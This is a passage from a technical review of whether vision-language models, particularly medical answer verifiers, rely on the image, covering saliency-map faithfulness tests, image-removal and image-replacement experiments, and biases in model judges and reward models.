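A measure that fails to predict correctness may still track how much a model uses the image. If a model relied on the image equally for every question and all its errors came from misreading it, a perfect measure of image use would not correlate with correctness. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, studied cases in which an image conflicts with what a model has learned. They found that attention in particular heads locates the regions that lead the model to follow the image, and does so more precisely than gradient-based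 methods. Attention in well-chosen heads can therefore indicate what influences an output, even if the average over all heads is a poor guide to whether the output is right.

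## Do the maps show what the output depends on?

A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it shows what the output depends on. Researchers test this by changing the model and checking whether the map changes (the randomisation test), or by removing the parts of the image that the map highlights and checking whether the output changes (the deletion test).

A map can be faithful without looking sensible. If a model classifies an X-ray as abnormal because of a hospital's label in the corner, a faithful map is bright over the label. A map that is bright over the lungs would look more convincing, but it would be wrong about what the model's output depends on.

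### Scrambling the model

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its saliency map looks much like the trained network's, the map mostly reflects the image and can't explain what the trained network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by randomising the weights layer by layer, starting from the output.

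Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every layer was randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the scores had become random. The outline remains because the method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the shapes in the image show through whatever the gradients are. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score can therefore look convincing even for a randomised network.

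The researchers also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no real link between the digit and its label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity check depends on the images. If an image has only one object, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. When images had several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check.

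The test is also easy to pass. Attention weights depend on what the model has learned, so scrambling the model would normally change an attention map. A map could therefore pass even if most of its weight were on attention sinks.

### The dispute over attention

The argument over whether attention explains a model's output began with text models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that very different attention weights could give nearly the same prediction. When they do, the model's actual weights can't be the only explanation of its output.

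Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that this depends on what one means by an explanation. They conceded that such alternative weights can exist. But when they fixed the weights in a simpler model, the alternatives worked less well than the original ones, so the original weights contained useful information about the input. One still has to test case by case whether a particular attention map is faithful.

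### A deletion test with numbers

In a deletion test, researchers hide the regions a map ranks highest and compare the effect with that of hiding random regions of the same size. In an invented example, a chest X-ray has four regions, one of which contains fluid. The candidate answer is that there is an effusion, and the verifier gives "correct" a probability of 0.90. Map A ranks the region with the fluid first, and map B ranks it third. The table shows the probability of "correct" as the researchers hide more regions.

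| Regions hidden | Map A's order | Map B's order | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With map A, hiding one region is enough to change the verdict to "incorrect". With map B, it takes three. The usual summary is the area under the deletion curve:

$$\text{deletion score} = \int_0^1 f(I \setminus I_k,\, T)\,dk$$

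Here $f$ is the probability of the original output, $I \setminus I_k$ is the image without its top-ranked share $k$, and $T$ is the text. Lower values are better. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.38 for map A, 0.66 for map B and 0.57 for the average order, so map B is worse than random.

The random control matters because hiding any part of an image may lower accuracy. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports that a model with a component trained to find relevant regions clearly passed this test. Its accuracy on V* Bench fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when the researchers masked the regions this component attended to, but only to 77.7% when they masked the same number of random regions.

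### When the text is enough

Deletion tests give a perfect map a bad score if the model can reach its output from the text alone, because hiding the right region then changes nothing. This problem is especially serious for verifiers.

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, illustrate this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They used a hand-drawn box as the map, and hiding its contents barely lowered the model's confidence. The reverse test, insertion, starts with a blank image and restores the top-ranked regions first. If the model can answer from the text alone, it is already confident when the image is blank, so even a random map gets a perfect score.

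Their alternative hides parts of the image and the text, separately and together, and computes

$$f(\text{both hidden}) - f(\text{image part hidden}) - f(\text{text part hidden}) + f(\text{nothing hidden})$$

Suppose $f$ starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.2 when the model lacks what it needs. If the model needs both parts, the score is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7. If either part is enough, the score is 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = −0.7. A high score means the map highlights parts of the image and text that the model needs together. Ky and colleagues found that methods adapted from language models did better on this measure than two methods designed for vision-language models.

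Outputs often stay the same when the image changes. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), disturbing the region relevant to the question left the output unchanged in 40% to 97% of cases, even though a simple classifier could detect the disturbance in the vision encoder's output. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of a model's answers on RePOPE, a version of POPE, stayed the same even under the strongest blur. More than 90% of those answers were correct.

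A flat deletion curve can mean that the map is bad or that the model isn't using the image. The second possibility is the lazy-verifier claim, so researchers can't test it with a deletion score alone.

### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* (2026) builds a map without using attention or gradients. The method cuts an image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows each strip to the model by itself, asking whether the thing in question is present. The score of a cell in the resulting eight-by-eight grid is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column:

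$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If the model gives a row 0.9 and a column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If another column gets 0.1, its cell in the same row gets 0.09. The whole map takes 16 runs of the model. If two objects are in different rows and columns, the map also wrongly highlights the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

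The researchers ran two tests. In the first, they asked the model to point to the object and measured how often the map ranked the cell containing that point above a random cell. In the second, they took questions the model had answered correctly, covered the eight highest-ranked cells (12.5% of the image) with grey, and counted how many answers changed. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B. RefCOCOg has descriptions of objects in photographs, TextVQA has questions about text in images, and GQA has questions about objects and their relations.

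| Map | Agreement with pointing (AUC, RefCOCOg) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion (hiding one cell at a time) | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Chefer and colleagues' gradient method | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, layer 15 | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout (combines layers) | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
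| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, hiding the cells that layer 15 attended to most changed more than twice as many answers as hiding random cells, but on GQA it changed no more than hiding random cells did. The faithfulness of this layer's attention therefore depends on the task, and the paper's conclusion that attention fails both tests is too strong for TextVQA.

Attention might also have a higher AUC at a different layer. The researchers describe layer 15 as the best of 36 layers, but the last layer has a higher AUC, so they presumably chose layer 15 on some other measure. The AUC depends on the model too. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention at the chosen layer had an AUC of 0.634, well above chance.

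AnswerMap's lead over occlusion in the deletion test is small. On TextVQA, it was under one percentage point for Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-8B, which is too small a difference to rank the two methods with at most 400 questions. The lead in the pointing test is larger, but that test favours AnswerMap because both the map and the pointing come from asking the model where something is. A model could point to a dog correctly and still have answered a question about it from the text.

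The paper also claims that its method guarantees reliance on the image. This guarantee holds for the map, because the strips differ only in what they show, but it doesn't hold for the model's original answer.

Attention's faithfulness also varies between inputs, according to *AnswerMap*'s summary of Song, Wang and colleagues' *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026). Often, no single region that the model attends to is necessary for the answer. For example, if a receipt showed the same total twice, the model could still read one copy when the other was hidden. An average over many images would not distinguish these cases from those where the attended region is necessary.

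Attention does better in some other studies. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) sums attention over all heads and layers in models that read charts, and reports that a deletion test supports the resulting maps.

### False claims that depend on the image

*AnswerMap* also reports results for false acceptance on POPE, where the model said "yes" 4,006 times, including 223 times when the object wasn't there. Hiding the region the map highlighted changed 69.5% of these false answers, while hiding a random region changed 11.2%. For correct "yes" answers, the figures were 41.0% and 1.4%.

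Hiding a small part of the image changed many of the false answers, so something in the image, and not only the text, probably helped produce them. It was perhaps an object that resembled the one in the question. If accepting a candidate works like saying "yes" on POPE, a model that accepts a wrong candidate may still have used the image. These results come from one general-purpose model answering simple questions, though, and medical verifiers may behave differently.

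### Medical models

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested maps on chest X-rays. They covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared this occlusion map with the model's attention, averaged over layers 10 to 20 at the last text token.

On the PadChest dataset, the rank correlation between the two maps was −0.098 for MedGemma-4B and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B (with an eight-by-eight grid). Patches with more attention tended to have slightly less effect on the answer. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlation for MedGemma was +0.061. All three values are close to zero, and the change of sign suggests that attention has no stable relationship with the effect of hiding a patch.

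Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137 between its attention and occlusion maps, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Covering a patch of the image barely affected its output, so the occlusion map contained almost no signal. Ranking the models by this correlation alone would have put LLaVA-RAD first, even though it used the image least.

The researchers also tested ordinary X-ray classifiers to show that their methods can recognise a good map. This control is weaker than they suggest. In the insertion test, the map of one classifier, DenseNet, beat a random map by 0.024, while the vision-language models' maps differed from random by up to 0.024. Only 20.9% of the saliency in DenseNet's map fell inside the areas radiologists had marked, about the same as the 21.4% for the best MedGemma map. Overlap with these areas shows only how plausible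 a map is, since a model may base its answer on something else.

### A grey patch is an unusual input

When a researcher covers part of an image with a grey square, the output may change because few training images contain such squares, rather than because of what the square hides. On an X-ray, healthy lung is dark and fluid is pale, so a grey square over healthy lung could look like disease.

*AnswerMap* provides evidence that hiding part of an image can change an answer the model can give without the image. On TextVQA questions that Qwen3-VL-4B answered the same way without the image, covering the map's region, an eighth of the image, still changed 22.0% of the answers. Covering random squares of the same size changed only 2.4%. The disruption therefore depends on where the square is, so a random control of the same size can't fully correct for it.

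Blurring the cells instead of covering them with grey tests whether the grey itself changes the answers. For AnswerMap on TextVQA, 54.0% of answers changed with blur and 53.4% with grey. Sadanandan and Behzadan also found that the effect persisted with blur when they tested CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, on VinDr-CXR. Hiding the marked region with grey lowered the model's preference for its answer by 0.568 more than hiding a random region did, and with blur this difference was 0.692. On PadChest, the difference with grey was only 0.038, and its confidence interval included zero. So whether CheXagent relies on the marked region seems to depend on the dataset, but its result on VinDr-CXR doesn't come from the grey colour alone.

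A better solution is to replace the finding with something realistic. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used an image editor to redraw the marked region of an X-ray without the disease. They kept a question only if this edit changed the model's answer and an edit to the rest of the image didn't. The second condition excludes cases where the model would respond to any edit.

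This left 1,880 cases across six models in which the answer depended on a known region. None of the 11 existing methods they tested found that region reliably. On one dataset, the method of Chefer and colleagues had the highest overlap score, 39%. This score is the area shared by the method's box and the marked region, divided by the total area the two cover. But its boxes included 99.9% of the marked region, and only 39% of their area was inside it, so they must have covered nearly the whole image. With occlusion, 60% of the boxes' area was inside the marked region, but the boxes missed almost two thirds of that region.

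Xiong and colleagues used only questions that the models answered correctly, because it is hard to say which region should have produced a wrong answer. Their results therefore don't show how faithful the maps are for false acceptances, which matter most for the lazy-verifier claim.

### Comparing maps from two roles

A difference between the generator's map and the verifier's map shows a difference in image use only if the maps are equally faithful in both roles. They may not be, even when both are made the same way. *NAS-PO* (2026) compared two training methods by hiding the 15% of patches that a model attended to most and, separately, the 15% it attended to least. The share of answers that changed differed between these two tests by 0.31 with one training method and by 0.13 with the other. Changing the prompt might also alter faithfulness, for instance by sending more of the image information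 through the text tokens.

The invented figures below show why a deletion test in each role isn't enough. They give the share of outputs that change when researchers hide part of the image.

| Part hidden | Generator | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked regions | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Random regions | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Whole image | 60% | 60% | 16% |

The two verifiers get the same result in the deletion test. Verifier 1 depends on the image as often as the generator does, but its map misses the relevant regions. Verifier 2 seldom depends on the image, but when it does, its map usually highlights the relevant regions. Only verifier 2 would support the lazy-verifier explanation, and only the last row of the table distinguishes it from verifier 1.

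Even these percentages are hard to compare if one role gives an open answer and the other a verdict. A small disturbance can change an open answer from "left lung" to "left lower lobe", but a verdict changes only if it switches between "correct" and "incorrect". The effects would be easier to compare if both roles used yes/no questions and the study measured the change in the logit difference instead of counting changed outputs.

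AnswerMap can't compare answering with checking in its present form, because it queries the model about each strip with its own prompt. The map for "effusion" would be the same whether the model had been answering the question or checking an answer. Attention and gradient maps come from the two roles directly, but Jin and colleagues didn't test the maps' faithfulness in either role in their original comparison. The gap of 2.7 percentage points could therefore reflect a change in how well the map tracks the model's use of the image, even if that use stayed the same.

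## Verifying with the image taken away

Heatmaps give only indirect evidence of whether a verdict depends on the image. A more direct test is to remove the image, run the verifier again and see whether its verdicts get worse.

Wu and colleagues ran this test in June 2025, almost a year before the lazy-verifier study. Their tables support a weaker conclusion than the claim in their introduction that the verifier "performs better without the image input".

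### Picking the best of several answers

The study used six models built on Qwen, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five were further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. The questions were 754 geometry problems from GeoQA170K and 1,000 questions from MathVista, which mixes mathematical diagrams with real-world images.

For each question, a model wrote four or eight answers with some randomness. It then picked the best one and gave a reason, either with or without seeing the image. The researchers compared this with majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no verifier. The table shows the percentage of GeoQA problems each method got right with four answers.

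| Model | Single answer | Chosen with image | Chosen without image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B (no reinforcement learning) | 13.8 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 |

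Only the two VLAA-Thinker models did better without the image. The other four did better with it, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, or one to five problems out of 754.

The rest of the results are equally mixed. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from including the image.

| Model | GeoQA, 4 answers | GeoQA, 8 answers | MathVista, 4 answers | MathVista, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
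| R1-VL-2B | +0.7 | +1.0 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| R1-VL-7B | +0.7 | −0.4 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | −4.1 | −4.5 | −1.8 | +3.3 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | −1.9 | −0.6 | +7.3 | +4.3 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.5 |

Including the image lowered accuracy in 10 of these 20 comparisons, raised it in 9 and made no difference in 1. The average change was −0.1 points, and the largest was a gain of 7.3 points.

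Many of the changes are also too small to interpret. Suppose only one of the two verifiers picks a right answer on a tenth of the GeoQA problems, or 75 problems. If each verifier were equally likely to be the right one on each problem, the net difference would have a standard deviation of about nine problems, or 1.1 points. Seven of the ten GeoQA changes would then be within one standard deviation of zero.

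The tables show no consistent benefit from the image, but they don't show that verifiers do better without it either. Wu and colleagues are more careful in their results section, where they write that verifiers "sometimes" do better without the image. In their abstract for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, they describe self-verification as weak "across both visual and textual modalities" and don't mention any advantage from removing the image.

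### A verifier that does worse than chance

The two largest GeoQA changes come from VLAA-Thinker-3B, but that verifier had another problem, as it did worse than random picking even with the image. Its accuracy was 27.5%, whereas picking one of the four answers at random should give about the same accuracy as a single answer, which was 44.2%.

Wu and colleagues say that the VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again instead of following the prompt and choosing a response. If so, removing the image may have helped only because it made the problem harder to solve again, which made the models more likely to follow the prompt. They don't report how often each verifier failed to choose, which would settle the question.

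The paper's title refers to the "aha moment", when a model writes something like "Wait, I made a mistake" and revises its answer. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for such moments and concluded that they don't make answers more accurate. Their figures, which appear to be for GeoQA, don't clearly support this conclusion. Accuracy on answers with an aha moment was 2.0 to 4.9 points above the model's best overall accuracy for three of the five models and below it for the other two. Answers with and without such moments may also come from problems of different difficulty, so this comparison can't show whether the revisions help.

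### Visual information in the candidates

A verifier without the image may still get information about it from the candidate answers, because the model wrote them with the image in its input. If three of four answers to a geometry problem give a marked angle as 40 degrees and the fourth gives it as 50, a verifier could reject the fourth without the diagram.

Majority voting uses neither the image nor the reasoning when it selects an answer, yet it beat both kinds of verifier in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Any information it uses from the image comes through the candidate answers. So even when a method selects well without the image, the image may still have been essential for generating the candidates.

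Some training methods rely on text carrying enough information to replace the image. In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), a model writes a description of the image that should be complete enough to answer the question. To test the description, the same model then answers using only that text.

A fairer version of Wu and colleagues' test would give the verifier the final answers without the reasoning and compare its choices with and without the image. The medical study is closer to this, because a candidate such as "right" contains almost no information about the X-ray. If a verifier accepts "right" equally often with and without the X-ray, a description in the text can't have replaced the image.

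Removing the image tests only whether the verdict depends on it, not which part of the image the verifier uses. Two verifiers could lose the same amount of accuracy without the X-ray even if one had relied on the fluid and the other on a tube inserted to drain it.

### Judges that barely need the image

Vision-language models also act as judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, compared six judges' choices with human preferences and computed an image reliance score:

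$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without the image}$$

The difference between scores with and without the image ranged from −1.0 to 2.9 percentage points on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and from 1.9 to 4.0 on VL-RewardBench. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference in 66.5% of cases with the image and 65.5% without it.

The image may have changed many choices despite these small differences, because the score is the share of choices that the image corrects minus the share that it spoils. If adding the image corrects 110 choices out of 1,000 and spoils 100, the score is one point, although 210 choices changed. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of a judge's labels that change when the image is added. It also keeps the image and deletes only the instruction to ignore it, to find out how many labels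 a change in the prompt alone can alter. Wu and colleagues' comparison would benefit from both measures.

The benchmark matters too, because people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the pairs on MLLM-as-a-Judge. GPT-4o rated informativeness, meaning how much explanation, fact or context an answer gave, without the image. A program that always picked the more informative answer would therefore agree with people about 68% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight judges for which Zou and colleagues report accuracy, reached 67.6%.

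GPT-4o often seems to have done something similar. It agreed with people in 85.3% of cases where they preferred the more informative answer, but in only 26.3% of cases where they preferred the less informative one. Part of this gap came from a preference for long answers. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, the gap shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

The image helped in the harder cases, where people preferred the less informative answer. The image reliance score was higher in these cases, and removing the image widened the gap between them and the other cases by up to 18.6 points. The judges used the image, but not enough to overcome their bias toward detailed wrong answers.

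In one example, a model judges two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first is that the name isn't visible, and the second gives a name that is supposedly on a bench. The model prefers the second, but when asked the question directly, it correctly answers that the image doesn't show the name. One would expect this failure from a lazy verifier, because the model does worse as a judge than as a generator. Zou and colleagues say that this failure is common but give no rate. The false acceptances in the medical study are different, because the model had already given the wrong answer as generator.

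### Reward models trained on image answers

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use to train other models. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from InternVL2-8B on three sets of paired answers and tested how often each model scored the better answer higher. They removed the image during training, during testing or both.

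| Image in training | Image in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model that never received an image was only 1.2 points worse on average than one that always did. POVID shows how this can happen. It created bad answers by inserting false details into good ones, and the insertions left traces in the wording. A model could learn to recognise these traces without checking whether the details were true.

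These shortcuts failed when the researchers tested models on datasets they weren't trained on. Average accuracy with images fell from 91.4% to 68.1%, and the model trained on POVID did worse than chance on one of the other datasets (47.8%). Li and colleagues then split the new test questions by whether the text-only models answered them correctly. The ordinary models, which had images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the questions that the text-only models got wrong. Some of that gap could come from hard or mislabelled questions, but a change to training also suggests that shortcuts contributed. Giving more weight to training examples that a text-only model got wrong raised average accuracy on the other datasets to 78.5%.

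The medical verifiers can't identify wrong answers by spotting traces of planted errors, because the wrong answers they check are the model's own. They could still rely on how plausible an answer sounds.

### A judge that does need the image

Other judging tasks give a very different result. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) has a model look for errors in translated comics, including translations that contradict the picture. The score is a semantic match rate, which appears to measure how often the model's reported errors match the known ones.

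| Input | Instructions to use the image | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | 57.9% |
| Actual page | No | 81.6% |
| Blank image | Yes | 52.0% |
| Actual page | Yes | 80.5% |

Two pairs of rows differ only in the image, so they allow fair comparisons. Adding the page to the text-only prompt raised the rate by 23.7 points, and replacing a blank image with the page raised it by 28.5. Comparing the blank image with text only would be misleading because the instructions in those prompts also differ.

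The judge with the page and no extra instructions also reported more errors than the text-only judge (an average of 1.40, against 1.11), which gave it more chances of a match. That can't explain the whole gain, because the other judge with the page reported only 1.20 and did almost as well. Vision-language models can use an image when judging, at least when the text doesn't offer an easy substitute.

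### Comparing probabilities with and without the image

A verdict can stay the same while its probability changes a lot, so comparing probabilities can detect effects that accuracy misses. Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, used this idea to detect wrong answers to medical questions. Their method, CEBaG, first has the model answer with the image. It then computes the probability of that same answer with and without the image:

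$$G = \log P(r \mid \text{image, question}) - \log P(r \mid \text{question})$$

Here $r$ is the answer, and $G$ is positive when the image makes the answer more likely. The method divides the size of $G$ by the number of tokens $L$, and combines the result with $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities when the image is present:

$$E = \frac{|G|}{L}, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma\,(1 + E)$$

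A higher score means the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. Suppose the answer is "left lung", with one token per word. The image raises the probability of "left" from 0.4 to 0.8 and leaves "lung" at 0.9. Then $G$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69, $E$ is 0.35, $\sigma$ is 0.06 and the score is about 0.08.

Asadi and colleagues tested four medical models on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, and also scored VQA-RAD's open questions separately. CEBaG had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. It averaged 67.9%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier method, which generates 20 answers to each question.

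Most of this comes from $\sigma$, which doesn't involve removing the image. By itself, $\sigma$ averaged 67.0%, while $E$ averaged 59.0%. However, if an answer is a single token, its standard deviation is zero, so the score is zero however wrong the answer is. $\sigma$ may therefore partly detect whether an answer is longer than one word.

Asadi and colleagues describe hallucinations as answers with weak sensitivity to the image, but their formula uses $E$ to give a higher hallucination score to answers that the image affected more. If they used $E$ in the same direction when testing it alone, wrong answers tended to depend on the image slightly more than right ones. We would expect the opposite if neglect of the image were the main cause of errors.

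$E$ also discards the sign of $G$, so an image that doubles the probability of an answer gets the same $E$ as one that halves it, although the first is evidence for the answer and the second is evidence against it.

### The same comparison for a verdict

For a verifier, the sign is the useful part. Since a verdict has two options, one can compare the log-odds of "correct", $\log(p/(1-p))$, with and without the image. Here are three invented false acceptances, all with a probability of 0.90 when the image is present:

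| Probability of "correct" without the image | Change in log-odds from the image | What the image did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | +0.2 | Very little |
| 0.50 | +2.2 | Supported the wrong candidate |
| 0.97 | −1.3 | Counted against the candidate, but not enough |

The first case fits the lazy-verifier explanation. In the second, the verifier relied on the image and was still wrong, perhaps because it misread the image. In the third, the verifier resembles Zou and colleagues' judges, which used the image but gave more weight to the text. A test that only counted verdicts couldn't distinguish the first and third cases, because in both the verifier accepts the candidate with or without the image.

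The result depends on what replaces the image. A medical verifier seldom receives a prompt about an X-ray with no X-ray attached, so its text-only probability may partly reflect the odd input. Mild distortion is a poor substitute. Asadi and colleagues found that rotating, cropping and blurring the image barely changed the answers' log-probabilities, which correlated at 0.94 to 0.999 with those for the original images. *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, 2026) uses pairs of original and noise images to train models whose confidence responds to what they can see. Noise keeps an image in the input but is itself unusual, which is one reason to use a different realistic image instead, as Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying*.

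## Replacing the image and pointing to the right region

If medical verifiers accept wrong answers because they pay too little attention to the image, replacing the image should hardly change their verdicts, and pointing them to the right region should help. Jin and colleagues tested both predictions in the later version of their paper. They also gave verifiers a written fact that settled the question, to find out how much a lack of evidence matters.

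### Differences between the two versions

The first version, dated 12 May 2026, contains the comparison in which generators had higher image saliency than verifiers. The later version omits this comparison from its main text and all eight appendices. The new tests count verdicts instead of measuring attention or gradients, so they don't repeat the comparison.

The versions also differ in their models and prompts. Several of the six models are newer. For example, the first version cites the technical report on Gemma 3, while the later one tests Gemma 4. The first verifier prompt allowed the verdicts "correct", "incorrect" and "uncertain", but the later prompt drops "uncertain", so an unsure verifier has to choose one of the other two. If it usually chooses "correct", it will accept more wrong answers than before, even if it uses the image in the same way. A difference in acceptance rates between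 the versions is therefore weak evidence about image use.

### Replacing the image with a similar one

For the replacement test, Jin and colleagues sampled 3,000 cases, with balanced numbers of right and wrong candidates. They replaced each image with its nearest neighbour, the most similar other image from the same dataset and the same type of question. To measure similarity, they used BiomedCLIP, an encoder for medical images that turns each image into a single vector, called an embedding. The similarity of two images with embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

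$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The question, the candidate and the prompt stayed the same.

The table covers the candidates that the verifier had accepted with the original image.

| Candidate | Accepted with the original image | Still accepted with the neighbour | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
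| Incorrect | 1,055 | 784 | 74.3% |
| Correct | 1,218 | 970 | 79.6% |

The gap between the two shares is 5.33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 9.93), although the paper's table misprints it as 0.00.

About three quarters of the false acceptances in the sample did not change when the image was replaced, but Jin and colleagues write that they don't interpret this as evidence that the verifier ignores the image. The other quarter changed, and the replacement image may show the same finding as the original. The nearest neighbour of an X-ray with fluid on the left could easily be another X-ray with fluid on the left, and a careful verifier should then give the same verdict.

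For correct candidates, a perfect verifier's survival rate would equal the share of neighbours for which the candidate was still right. The researchers don't report this share, so we can't tell whether 79.6% is too high.

The models' leniency also makes survival likely. A verifier that ignored the image and had no randomness in its output would keep 100% of its acceptances. At the other extreme, suppose each model judged the new image entirely afresh and accepted wrong candidates at its usual rate, $p_m$ for model $m$. With equal numbers of wrong candidates per model, the share of false acceptances that survived would be

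$$\frac{\sum_m p_m^2}{\sum_m p_m} = \frac{3.18}{4.26} \approx 74.6\%$$

using the six false acceptance rates from the later version. The observed share, 74.3%, is almost the same. This calculation is rough because it treats all of a model's questions alike. Random decoding could also change some verdicts without any influence from the image. Still, it shows that a survival rate of three quarters is compatible with verdicts that depend heavily on the image.

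The changed verdicts are ambiguous too, because a verifier might react to a new image without using what it shows. *It's Not What the Image Shows* tested this with 200 sentences that contain a phrase with both a literal and a figurative reading. Thirteen models had to label each sentence from the text alone. Adding an image of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and an image of the opposite reading changed 19.4%. When a model's label differed between the two images, it moved towards the reading shown only 37% of the time. Unlike these labels, answers in the medical task should depend on the image, but a changed verdict alone can't show that the verifier compared the candidate with the new X-ray.

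### Swaps that change the right answer

Swapping the image is easier to interpret when the swap changes the right answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took POPE questions about objects that were in the photograph and used Gemini 3 to replace each object with an unrelated one, so that the right answer changed from "yes" to "no". Six models answered "yes" in 93% to 99% of cases with the original photographs, and still did so in 27% to 63% of cases with the edited ones.

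These models used the object, because removing it eliminated many of the "yes" answers. They also seem to have used the rest of the scene. Lan and colleagues found that after the swap, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" was still well above its value with no image. Similarly, a chest drain on an X-ray could make a medical verifier more likely to accept "effusion" even if no fluid remained.

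A replacement test needs several controls to distinguish a response to the finding from a response to any change. An experiment in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) includes them. It asks the model for a count, replaces the keys and values of the image tokens, and leaves the text tokens unchanged. In one condition, the replacements are computed from the same image, to check that the procedure itself does no damage. In two others, they come from edited images with different correct counts. In the last, they come from an edited image with the same correct count as the original.

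A medical version of the test could give the verifier the original X-ray again, an edited X-ray with the fluid on the other side, and one with a change unrelated to the question. If the unrelated change altered as many verdicts as moving the fluid did, the verifier would be reacting to image changes in general. Testing the generator on the same images would also show whether it depends on the finding more than the verifier does. Jin and colleagues' replacement test can't show this because it covers only the verifier.

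### Marking or cropping the relevant region

A verifier may depend on the image and still miss the relevant region. Jin and colleagues tested this on SLAKE, whose images come with boxes around organs and findings. They either marked the relevant box on the image or cropped the image to it, so the verifier no longer had to find the region.

The effect was measured on discrimination, the share of correct candidates accepted minus the share of incorrect candidates accepted. A perfect verifier scores 100 points and one that accepts everything scores 0. Balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the discrimination, so a 10-point gain in discrimination is a 5-point gain in balanced accuracy.

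| Change to the image | Incorrect candidates accepted | Correct candidates accepted | Discrimination (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region marked | −7.63 | −6.35 | +1.28 (−7.95 to 10.99) |
| Cropped to region | −13.74 | −23.81 | −10.07 (−24.86 to 4.34) |

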